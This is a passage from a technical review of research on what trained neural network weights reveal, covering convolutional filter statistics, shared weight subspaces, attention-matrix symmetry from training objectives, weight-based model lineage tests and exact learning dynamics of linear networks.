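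*An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper's first report on the collection, covered 391 networks and 525 million filters. The largest shifts in filter distribution were between individual architectures, while those between classifiers of the ResNet family were negligible and mostly independent of the training data. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that developers can pre-train an image network on almost any dataset that is large and varied enough.

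The makeup of the groups limits what this shows about data. Of the 647 networks, 355 were trained on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The "plants" category contains only one network, and "textures" contains only one discriminator. Some networks had been pre-trained on another dataset. A shift between two categories may therefore come from their architectures, and a small shift may come from shared pre-training.

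Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the remaining shifts to degenerated layers, in which most filters are close to zero or near copies of each other. They tested this by removing such layers, but found no clear correlation between a group's share of degenerated layers and its shift from other groups. They suspect the problem was their thresholds for classifying layers as degenerated.

### The medical outliers

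Medical scans at first looked like a strong counterexample. The histograms for networks trained on CT and MRI scans had sharp spikes, as if many of the filters were copies of a few patterns. The spikes could have meant that scans need their own filters because they look nothing like everyday photographs.

In *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper examined the medical networks one family at a time. Three were CompNet networks, which outline the brain in MRI scans. Four were UNets, three for lungs and one for brains, and nine others worked on chest X-rays. Only the CompNet networks had the spikes. Those three networks had dominated the medical group because they contain so many filters, about 1.8 million each.

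CompNet has an unusual design in which an encoder compresses the scan and feeds two decoders, one that draws the brain and one that draws everything else. An auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, then processes the combined result. In some layers, the weights in each filter take roughly two values, and these filters cluster at a few points in the histograms. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that these layers belong to the auto-encoder because they come late in the network, but the original code was too tangled for them to prove it.

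Gavrikov and Keuper compared networks of the same architecture trained on different kinds of images. UNets trained on medical scans differed only slightly from UNets trained on pictures of cars, and the same was true of DenseNet-121 networks trained on X-rays and on ImageNet. They conclude that medical networks do not learn fundamentally different filters.

The spikes appear in one design and not in other networks for the same kind of scan, so architecture explains them. But it does not explain every difference in the comparison. A UNet trained on seismic data differed strikingly from the other UNets. The biggest outlier among the DenseNets was an X-ray network trained on a pneumonia dataset from the competition site Kaggle. It had the same architecture as the other X-ray networks and worked on the same kind of image, so the difference must come from the particular dataset, the training procedure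 or chance.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that such shifts may reflect how oversized a network is for its dataset, and that they may vanish in a larger sample. Testing this would require several seeds per dataset. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a broad category such as "medical" is a poor predictor of a network's filters.

### Filters that fit other networks

The filters in an ordinary layer both detect patterns and help combine channels, which makes deep-layer filters hard to interpret. Depthwise-separable networks split the two jobs. Each depthwise filter, often 7×7, processes a single channel, and separate pointwise weights combine the results. *Unveiling the Unseen*, which analyses millions of depthwise filters, reports that they fall into a few clusters, which resemble differences between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) blobs and related patterns that respond to edges.

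Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, propose that depthwise filters tend towards general sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they trained ConvNeXt Tiny, a depthwise-separable network, on the man-made objects in ImageNet. They then copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the other weights on the natural objects.

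| Depthwise filters in the new network | Accuracy on natural objects |
|---|---|
| Learned from the natural objects | 86.9% |
| Copied from the man-made objects | 86.9% |
| Copied, then shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three layers only and repeated | 86.9% |

In an earlier experiment of this kind, from 2014, accuracy fell as more layers were transferred, which led researchers to believe that deep filters specialise. Babaiee and colleagues repeated it with ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, which kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 convolutional layers copied. Smaller ResNets kept considerably less.

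They also trained a small ConvNeXt on each of six datasets, including food photographs, hand-drawn sketches and flowers, and moved the filters between every pair, with ImageNet as an additional source. Filters from larger datasets consistently did better than those from smaller ones, however different the images were. For example, filters learned from 75,000 food photographs improved a network trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs from about 4,000 pictures.

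Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of filters that could replace those in a trained network. They replaced each filter f with a·g + b, where g is the closest match from a short list and a and b are numbers fitted to f. With a list of only eight, the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Huge, which has 49,632 depthwise filters, fell from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. With eight random filters, its accuracy was 0.09%, about chance for 1,000 categories. The list came from a search on a smaller ConvNeXt V2, but it also worked on HorNet Small, a different architecture, where accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.1%. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) adds that idealised filters derived from a mathematical theory of vision do almost as well as learned ones.

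This is the most striking support for the view, because the networks keep working after the exchange. However, it shows that the filters are interchangeable, which is weaker than showing that they are the same. In the transfer tests, the pointwise weights could adapt to whatever filters they received, and those weights can differ with the data. The advantage of large source datasets also suggests that depthwise filters carry some mark of their training data, if only of its amount.

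The eight-filter replacement involved networks that classify ImageNet pictures, so it is better evidence of similarity across architectures than across datasets. It also lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the network, so the differences that the eight patterns leave out are small but not all noise.

### One subspace for hundreds of models

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) extends the claim from small filters to whole weight matrices and from images to language. The hypothesis is that networks of the same architecture use the same few directions in each layer, whatever their task, data and starting weights.

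For each layer, the method pools the matrices of all the models and subtracts an average. It treats the columns of all the matrices as one set of vectors and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they vary most. It keeps the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the variance, and it can do the same for the rows. Each model is then represented by its coefficients for the shared directions. Projecting a model onto the subspace spanned by these directions means rebuilding its weights from them alone.

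Kaushik and colleagues pooled about 500 Vision Transformers (image networks), 50 Llama 3 8B models, 177 GPT-2 models and a few Flan-T5 models. They also used 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning trains while leaving the base model unchanged. They report the variance mostly in plots. For the Mistral adapters, they say most of the information lies in 16 or fewer directions per layer, and for the other collections they say the top few directions capture most of the variance.

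The table gives average accuracies before and after projection for three groups of image classifiers.

| Models projected | Starting weights | Original | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Vision Transformers outside the pool | Varied, not sorted by origin | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 ResNet-50 networks | Some fine-tuned, some from scratch | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| 9 ResNet-50 networks, on unseen tasks | All from scratch | 81.0% | 77.9% |

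Some losses were larger than the averages. In the second group, the cats-and-dogs network's score fell from 93.5% to 83.8%, while the satellite-image network lost hardly anything. Kaushik and colleagues also rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the directions that their method discards, and the rebuilt adapters performed far worse. The shared directions therefore hold much of what makes the adapters work.

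Most of the largest collections, however, consist of related models. All 500 Mistral adapters belong to one base model, and the 50 Llama models are fine-tuned. The Vision Transformers were taken without filtering from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Kaushik and colleagues describe their initialisations as varied, but many published Vision Transformers are fine-tuned copies of a few popular ones, so a good number probably share starting weights.

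A shared base model can produce overlap when the method compresses only one side of a matrix. The method then subtracts a single average per row, which leaves most of the base in the pooled weights. If fine-tuning changed the weights by 1% of their size, the changes would account for only about 0.01% of the variance, so directions that fit the base would fit every model fine-tuned from it, whatever the training data. Compressing both sides of an ordinary matrix avoids this because the method then subtracts the average model.

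The adapters avoid it too, since they contain only the changes. But the changes may still overlap, because fine-tuning adds up gradients, and models that start from the same weights and don't move far compute all their gradients at nearly the same point.

Collections trained from scratch are therefore the better test, but they are much smaller. Kaushik and colleagues analysed the nine ResNet-50 networks, 20 networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape, and 20 StyleGAN2 image generators. They report that the rebuilt StyleGAN2 generators produce images of comparable quality, even when a generator was not used to estimate the subspace. They also score how reliable a subspace each collection can yield, based on the number of models and signs of good training, and call all three scores low (0.018 for the ResNets, 0.150 for the shapes and 0.057 for the image generators). They still consider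 the ResNet result significant, but say the small number of independently trained models is a recurring limitation. Accuracy after projection also depends on how many directions the method keeps, because a large enough subspace can reproduce any network, related or not.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different question, namely how well one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. The ideal predictor for each task must belong to a Hilbert space, a space of functions in which lengths and angles are defined, and must have a length of at most B. Each trained network must, with high probability, come within a known distance η of its ideal predictor. Finally, there must be a gap γ between the last eigenvalue that the analyst keeps and the first one left out. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

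error ≤ (2/γ) × (3B² √(ln(2/δ)/T) + 2B η̄ + η̄²),

where T is the number of tasks, η̄ is the average of the distances and, in the last term, η̄² stands for the average of their squares. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the first term but does nothing for the other two, which depend on how well each network has learned its task.

The theorem would hold even if the directions left out were important, so it does not imply that a small shared subspace exists. It also applies to predictors, not weights. To connect the two, Kaushik and colleagues assume that all models start from the same weights and stay close enough to them for a linear approximation. The theory therefore fits the fine-tuned collections best, and they present it as motivation, "not as a proof of universality".

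Even if models shared a subspace perfectly, their weights could still carry a signature of the data, because their coefficients can differ. Kaushik and colleagues adapted a Vision Transformer to new tasks by training about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, was 90.1%, compared with 92.8% for full training. On flowers, it was 90.1%, compared with 98.8%. If so few numbers can hold most of what a network needs for its task, a shared subspace might make the data easier to infer from the weights, because an analyst could focus on those coefficients.

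### Small differences and many filters

Even if the groups look alike on average, it does not follow that the data leave no readable trace. For example, if a coefficient follows a bell curve in networks trained on dataset A, and the same curve shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation in networks trained on dataset B, the two curves overlap by 96% and look almost identical on a plot. Someone who guesses the dataset from one filter, by checking which side of the midpoint between the two curves its coefficient falls on, will be right 52% of the time.

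But a network has many filters, and averaging over n independent ones divides the random scatter by √n. The chance of a correct guess becomes Φ(0.05√n), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Filters averaged | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Even ResNet-14, one of the smaller networks in the filter collection, has about 303,000 filters. Having so many filters to examine may be how meta-classifiers can identify a network's training dataset with accuracy well above chance, although the weights of different networks look so similar.

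The calculation overstates how often the guesses would be correct, because filters in the same network share a seed and a training history and so are not independent. If the seed alone typically moved a network's average by a tenth of a standard deviation, the guesses would be at most 69% correct, however many filters one averaged.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of this hypothetical difference with the effect of the seed. For two bell curves of equal width, D is the square of the distance between their means in standard deviations, so the difference in this example amounts to a shift of 0.01. That would seem negligible next to the mean shifts of 0.58 to 0.90 between networks in the collection. But it is about 19 times the upper limit that Gavrikov and Keuper found for retraining ResNet-9 with new seeds, so it would be easy to detect in that architecture. In MobileNetV2, where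 new seeds produced shifts of up to 0.026, it could be indistinguishable from the effect of the seed.

Gavrikov and Keuper's collection also includes 17 architectures that they trained on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same settings, and here the weights do differ. Both datasets consist of 60,000 photographs of the same size, but CIFAR-10 has 10 categories instead of 100. On average, the networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more filters close to zero, and the filters in their deeper layers were more alike. Gavrikov and Keuper interpret this as degeneration in networks that are too large for an easy problem, and do not count it as a difference in filter structure. Someone trying to learn about the training data from the weights could still use it as a clue to how difficult the data were.

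## The view that architecture and training procedure shape the weights most

On the third view, networks' weights differ mostly because of their architecture and training procedure. Two results described earlier fit this view. The odd filters in medical networks came from one unusual design, and Eilertsen and colleagues' meta-classifiers could identify a network's initialisation from a fragment of its weights more easily than its training dataset.

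Neither result explains how a design choice leaves a detectable signature in the weights. For a few choices, researchers have proposed a mechanism and tested it by changing the choice and retraining the model.

### Stripes in the last convolutional layer

In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) report horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of image networks trained on ImageNet. The pattern was so regular that they first took it for a bug. For each unit in that layer, they examined the weights that connect it to the layer before, which form a small grid of positions with many channels at each position. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise the channels as three recurring combinations, which they displayed as red, green and blue. The same stripes appeared in unit after unit of the last layer, and no other layer looked like it.

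In a horizontal stripe, the weights change from the top of the grid to the bottom but hardly at all from left to right. The unit's response therefore depends on whether one feature lies above another, but only slightly on horizontal position.

The stripes appear in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. Petrov and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks process the output of the last convolution. Most modern image networks use global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map of the image with its average over all positions. AlexNet instead passes the values at all positions to a fully connected layer without averaging them.

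Averaging discards position. If a channel is 1 at one place on a 7×7 map and 0 everywhere else, its average is 1/49 wherever that place is. A filter just before the averaging can preserve some information about position. For example, a unit with positive weights for a "sky" channel in its top row and a "grass" channel in its bottom row, which gives a positive output only when both are present, responds to sky above grass, and that response contributes to the average. Petrov and colleagues suggest that training produces the stripes for this reason. AlexNet does not need them because its fully connected layer can treat high and low positions differently, and that layer's weights do vary strongly with height.

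They tested the idea on a simplified network with six groups of convolutions, global average pooling and a final layer with 1,001 outputs. It reliably developed stripes in its last convolutional layer and usually in the two before it. When they removed the global average pooling and retrained the network, the stripes disappeared. This change also increased the final layer from about 0.5 million weights to 25 million, and the network overfitted, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of how the network treats position.

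In another version, the network averaged each row of the map but kept the rows separate, so the final layer still received the height of each feature. If the stripes exist only to preserve height, this change should have removed them. They vanished from the last convolutional layer, but clear stripes remained in the layer before it, which surprised the researchers. The researchers then removed the pooling from the three standard networks and trained them from scratch. InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 lost their stripes, but VGG19 kept them. Pooling is probably a cause of the stripes, but it doesn't fully explain them.

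Petrov and colleagues also rotated every training image by 90 degrees and changed nothing else. The stripes became vertical in the simplified network and in all three standard ones. The images therefore determine the direction of the stripes, although the architecture largely determines whether they form. Petrov and colleagues call the banding a product of the dataset. Someone who found vertical stripes in an unknown network could reasonably guess that its training images had been turned sideways. They probably couldn't tell whether the images showed faces or dogs, since upright photographs of either have a top and a bottom.

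### Predicting in one direction or both

Language models offer a cleaner test, because developers train similar architectures with two different objectives. Models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, while models such as GPT-2 learn to predict each word from the words before it. Both are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) by an embedding, a list of d numbers.

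In a transformer's attention layers, the model computes a score for how much token i should draw on token j. It multiplies the embedding x_i by a query matrix W_q and x_j by a key matrix W_k, and takes the dot product of the results. The two matrices therefore affect the score only through their product:

score_ij = x_iᵀ W_qk x_j, with W_qk = W_q W_kᵀ.

Many different pairs of W_q and W_k have the same product, so comparing products instead of raw weights avoids some meaningless variation.

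Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that the training objective shapes the query-key product W_qk. They ignore the softmax applied to the attention scores and treat W_qk as if training adjusted it directly. Under these simplifications, each time the model uses token j to predict token i, training adds the matrix β_ij x_i x_jᵀ to W_qk, where β_ij is a number that depends on the error.

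Suppose x_i is (1, 2), x_j is (3, 1) and β_ij is 1. The added matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If the model also uses token i to predict token j, and β_ji is also 1, training adds a second matrix with the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). This is the first matrix mirrored across its diagonal, so their sum, with the rows (6, 7) and (7, 4), is symmetric. Training in both directions produces such pairs. Next-token training uses each pair of positions in only one direction, so it never adds the mirrored matrix.

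The argument depends on β_ij and β_ji being about equal, meaning that the two tokens are about equally useful for predicting each other. It also overstates the number of pairs. BERT-style training usually hides only 15–30% of the tokens, and a pair gets both matrices in the same step only if both of its tokens are hidden. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric in practice.

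To measure symmetry, they split a matrix M into a symmetric part, S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (M − Mᵀ)/2. The symmetry score is

s = (‖S‖² − ‖A‖²) / ‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. (The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts its stated range of −1 to 1.) A symmetric matrix scores 1, an antisymmetric one −1, and a large random one about 0. In the example, the first matrix alone scores 0.5 and the sum scores 1.

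Saponati and colleagues also argue that next-token training should make W_qk directional, meaning that a few columns become much longer than the rest, where the length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This part of the theory is weaker. They consider one token that serves as context for many others, and assume that its embedding varies equally in all coordinates while the embeddings of the predicted tokens vary more in some coordinates than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of those embeddings, the expected squared length of any column, divided by that of row m, is

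tr(Σ) / (d Σ_mm),

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The ratio is above 1 for rows whose coordinate varies less than average, but below 1 for rows whose coordinate varies more. Under these assumptions, all columns have the same expected length and the rows differ, so the proof does not explain why the unusually long vectors should be columns.

The theory also requires most tokens to serve as context more often than as targets. A token at position k in a text of N tokens is context for the N − k tokens after it, while the model predicts it from the k − 1 tokens before it. If words came in random order, the two roles would balance, and Saponati and colleagues note that the two objectives would then not differ in this respect. This supposed mark of the objective therefore depends on a property of the data, the order of words in real text.

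Directionality can be measured, whatever its theoretical basis. The directionality score compares the total length of unusually long rows with that of unusually long columns. It is 1 if only rows are unusually long and −1 if only columns are. Saponati and colleagues measured dozens of published models, and the table gives the median score across layers for ten of them.

| Model | Objective | Symmetry | Directionality |
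|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | Both directions | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-base | Both directions | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Both directions | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| BERT-tiny | Both directions | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ModernBERT-base | Both directions | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | Next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | Next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |
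| Llama 3.1 405B | Next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Symmetry separates the two groups well, except that ModernBERT, at 0.18, is only as symmetric as the most symmetric next-token models. Directionality separates them less well. BERT-tiny has the most negative score of all the models, even though its training was bidirectional. Something besides the objective also affects symmetry, since Llama 2 scores 0.12 and 0.17 in its two smaller sizes but 0.02 in its largest, which has 70 billion weights.

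Published models also differ in their data, size and settings, so Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models of one design with each objective on three datasets: Wikipedia, a set of online comments, and a large crawl of web text. Both scores started near zero. On all three datasets, the models trained in both directions became more symmetric, and the next-token models became more directional. This is good evidence that the objective causes the difference across quite different kinds of text.

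### The mark of the starting weights

In the same study, Saponati and colleagues also tested the effect of initialisation by starting some of their BERT-style models with identical query and key matrices, which makes W_qk perfectly symmetric. These models lost some of the symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than models with ordinary random starting weights, so the choice of starting weights still had an effect after long training.

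Random starting weights can leave a far more individual mark, which a model can pass on to versions fine-tuned from it. According to *modelDNA* (2026), a system for tracing the origins of published models, earlier research established that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a base model's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) counts two models as independent if their starting weights came from different random seeds, even if they learned from the same data. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, its tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, so those matches are very unlikely to be due to chance.

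Unrelated models also resemble each other, which makes such tests harder. For one coarse measure, the spread of the attention weights in each layer, *modelDNA* cites correlations above 0.9 between a model and its descendants, but also roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between unrelated models. A good test has to remove what even unrelated models have in common.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, do this for networks built from residual blocks, which include nearly all large language models. A residual block does not replace its input but adds a correction to it:

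x_next = x + W_out σ(W_in x).

For each block, they compute the product M = W_out W_in. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units does not change it. In the two-unit toy network described earlier, W₂W₁ remains (10, 5) after swapping the units, or after doubling the weights into unit A and halving the weight out of it.

In a trained residual network, the diagonal entries of M tend to share a sign, usually negative, so M partly resembles a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury used this regularity to match each W_in with its W_out in six families of language models. They matched every pair correctly, compared with at most 4% in networks with random weights.

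This regularity depends on the architecture. Thakur and Khoury trained a 24-block network on CIFAR-10 with and without the connection that adds the input back. They could match all the pairs when the network had this connection but only 3% when it didn't, about as many as by chance, although it learned about equally well both ways. They suspect that the regularity arises because W_in and W_out together compute a single correction, so training adjusts them in a coordinated way, but they call this explanation plausible rather than proven.

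Because independently trained networks share the regularity, it cannot reveal ancestry. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

E = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where I is the identity matrix and d is the number of rows. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), its diagonal sums to −4, so the subtracted part is −2 times the identity, and E has the rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The entries of E, scaled to a total length of 1, serve as the block's signature. To compare two models, the method pairs up their blocks so that the signatures agree as well as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The score is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

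For their main test on language models, Thakur and Khoury trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 30 million weights each, on a collection of simple stories. They then altered these models and compared each altered model with its original. The changes included quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer distinct values, and pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The table shows the results for three originals that they kept aside for testing.

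| Compared with the original | Pairs | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Copy with a merged adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30–70% of weights pruned | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| New model trained to imitate it | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained model | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, so the two groups' scores are far apart. In a test with small networks, Thakur and Khoury blended a reference model with an unrelated one, either by averaging their weights in different proportions or by copying some blocks from one into the other. The scores rose almost steadily with the reference model's share of the weights.

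They also compared Llama 2 7B with published models. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had undergone extensive further training, scored only 0.336. Seven independent models with the same architecture all scored within 0.0004 of zero. (The text gives a limit of 0.00005, which the score listed for one of them, OpenLLaMA, exceeds.)

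Thakur and Khoury declare two models related if their score exceeds every score from a set of independent models. With seven independent models, the smallest p-value the method can give is 1/8, so the formal guarantee is weak. The wide gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is more persuasive, but it does not provide an error rate.

Cosine similarity between raw weights separates related from unrelated models as well as Thakur and Khoury's score does, as long as nobody has tried to disguise the models. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four public models, the cosine similarity fell by 0.93 to 0.99, while their score changed by less than one part in ten million.

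A more thorough disguise might defeat it. The list of numbers that passes from block to block can also be reordered. Doing so consistently throughout the network, including any scaling factors attached to the list, leaves the function unchanged but would scramble the entries of E. Thakur and Khoury explain why the scaling factors in common language models rule out most rotations of this list, but their reasoning does not exclude a simple reordering.

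### What a match proves

A high score is strong evidence that two models descend from the same trained weights. It does not show which came first, because the score is the same in both directions. Researchers can sometimes recover the order from a larger collection of models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructs family trees from weights. In one of its tests, three image networks fine-tuned from the same parent with different seeds each lay closer to the parent than to each other.

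A match does not show that two models learned from the same data. Vicuna and CodeLlama both match Llama 2, although their developers trained them further on different material. Conversely, Thakur and Khoury's independent models all learned from the same stories but scored 0.003 against each other.

The same distinction appears when one model is trained to imitate another. Thakur and Khoury's imitators started from fresh random weights and scored almost zero on their lineage test, although training had made their answers somewhat more like the original's. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which describes another lineage test, reports scores of 0.999 to 1.000 after several alterations, including what it calls data distillation. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned from another model's outputs, but its developers had started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The test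 compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the high score reflects the weights it started from rather than the model it learned from.

Showing that a model comes from a particular training run, including its data, requires other evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses a model's behaviour instead of its weights. Language models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones, so someone who knows the order of the examples in a training run can check whether a model predicts the later ones better. The test found a significant correlation between pythia-6.9b-deduped's predictions and the order of its training examples, but almost none for pythia-6.9b, an independently trained relative.

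A model's ancestry can still provide indirect information about its training data. If its weights match those of a base model whose developers have published the training data, the published record shows part of what the model was trained on.

Independent models may also share marks of their data despite the near-zero scores. Two networks may learn similar things from the same stories but store them in different coordinates, and the score would miss the similarity. A fairer test would check whether independent models score higher when trained on the same data than when trained on different data. One of Thakur and Khoury's benchmarks, which uses small networks trained on artificial tasks, includes both kinds of pair, but their table pools the results.

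The same benchmark also contains slight evidence that the data matter. Networks fine-tuned towards a different target had an average score of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for a group that included fine-tuning on the original task. The new task apparently changed the weights more, but the signs of ancestry were still much stronger.

### Holding the procedure fixed

Those who think that weights record the data can accept nearly all of this, because the effect of the data can still be detectable when architecture and training procedure have larger effects. Suppose that, for some measurement, changing the architecture shifts the result by 10, changing the data shifts it by 1, and changing the seed shifts it by 0.1. The effect of the data is easy to miss in a collection of mixed architectures, but easy to find among networks with the same architecture, where it is ten times the effect of the seed.

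Which factor shapes the weights most depends on the collection of networks being compared. A factor that all the networks share, whether architecture or dataset, explains none of the differences between them. The published networks that Gavrikov and Keuper gathered vary widely in design, but more than half were trained on ImageNet, so architecture was always likely to play a large role.

Several studies avoid this by keeping the procedure fixed while they vary the data. The rotation experiment is the simplest case, since only the orientation of the images changed. Kurtenbach and Shamir's networks and Gavrikov and Keuper's CIFAR pairs were also trained with a fixed procedure, and Huang and colleagues kept even the starting weights the same. In all of these studies the data left some mark on the weights, even if it reflected only how hard the data were to learn.

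None of these designs can rank the two influences, because each varies mainly one of them. To rank them, researchers would have to vary both and repeat each combination with several seeds. Saponati and colleagues come close by using two objectives and three datasets, but they use the datasets to confirm that the effect of the objective holds across them, not to measure the effect of the data.

Their experiment also shows that nobody can hold the training procedure fixed in every respect. They trained each model for 200,000 steps with 256 examples per step, or about 51 million examples. That is roughly 320 passes through the 159,000 online comments, eight through Wikipedia, and about 1% of the web crawl. A difference between the resulting weights could therefore come from the content of the texts or from how often the model saw them. Fixing the number of passes instead would have meant training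 the models for very different numbers of steps.

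## Whether the data show in the singular values or in the singular vectors

The singular vectors of a weight matrix are directions, and its singular values are the strengths of those directions. Training data could leave traces in either. For one simple kind of network, mathematicians can calculate exactly what information about the data each contains.

### A network with an exact solution

A linear network has no activation function such as ReLU, so one with two layers computes W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same thing, but using two changes how the weights develop during training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) analyses such networks mathematically. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the same approach to model how people learn concepts.

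Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. If training minimises the squared error, the data affect the weights only through a matrix Σ. Each of its entries is the average, over the training examples, of one output multiplied by one input. Saxe and colleagues call this the input–output correlation matrix, although its entries can be larger than 1. With very small steps, the weights change according to

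τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

where t counts passes through the data and τ is larger when the steps are smaller. Both changes shrink to zero as W₂W₁ approaches Σ. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the product of the two layers therefore converges to the correlation matrix of the data.

A singular value decomposition splits Σ into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s. If the starting weights are small and balanced between the layers, each mode develops independently of the others. When a mode has reached strength a in the product, each layer carries √a of it, and

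τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow while a is tiny, fastest at a = s/2, and slow again near s. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

For example, let Σ have the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Its singular values are 4 for the direction in which both inputs rise together and 1 for the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The table shows the strength of both modes over time, starting from 0.01.

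| Time (in units of τ) | Stronger mode | Weaker mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The network has almost finished learning the stronger mode when it has barely started learning the weaker one. At the end of training, each layer has singular values 2 and 1, the square roots of 4 and 1.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the properties than the difference between birds and fish, so it has a larger singular value and the network learns it earlier.

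In this model, the singular values come from the data but do not identify it. A second dataset whose Σ has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same learning curves and final singular values. In that dataset, each output depends on only one input, which shows in the input and output directions. The singular values also depend on the architecture. A one-layer network ends up with 4 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, although its input and output directions match those of the two-layer network.

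The directions have a limitation of their own. The finished layers are

W₁ = R √A Vᵀ and W₂ = U √A Rᵀ,

where V and U contain the input and output directions of the data, A contains the strengths, and R is a rotation that the data do not determine. Two networks that start from different seeds will agree on V and U but not on R. The data therefore fix the directions on the input side of the first layer and the output side of the last, while the directions on the hidden side are arbitrary.

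Few real networks meet the conditions of this derivation, because most have activation functions and correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels. Even in a linear network, correlated inputs change the end point to Σ multiplied by the inverse of the inputs' correlation matrix. Real training also takes larger, noisier steps, often includes weight decay, and may stop before the weak modes have developed. The starting weights matter too, and *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues) extends the exact solutions to linear networks that already contain knowledge when training begins, as in fine-tuning. The order of learning seems more robust than the exact values, since a nonlinear network that Saxe and colleagues cite also separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish.

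### The spectrum of a matrix that has learned nothing

The Marchenko–Pastur law, the baseline for untrained weights, applies to large matrices. Let W have m rows and n columns, with n no larger than m, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance v. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/m then lie between

λ₋ = v(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = v(1 + √q)², with q = n/m,

and their density between these edges is

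ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqvλ).

For q = 1/4 and v = 1, the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The singular values of a matrix with 400 rows and 100 columns then range from 10 to 30, so a random matrix stretches some directions three times as much as others even without training.

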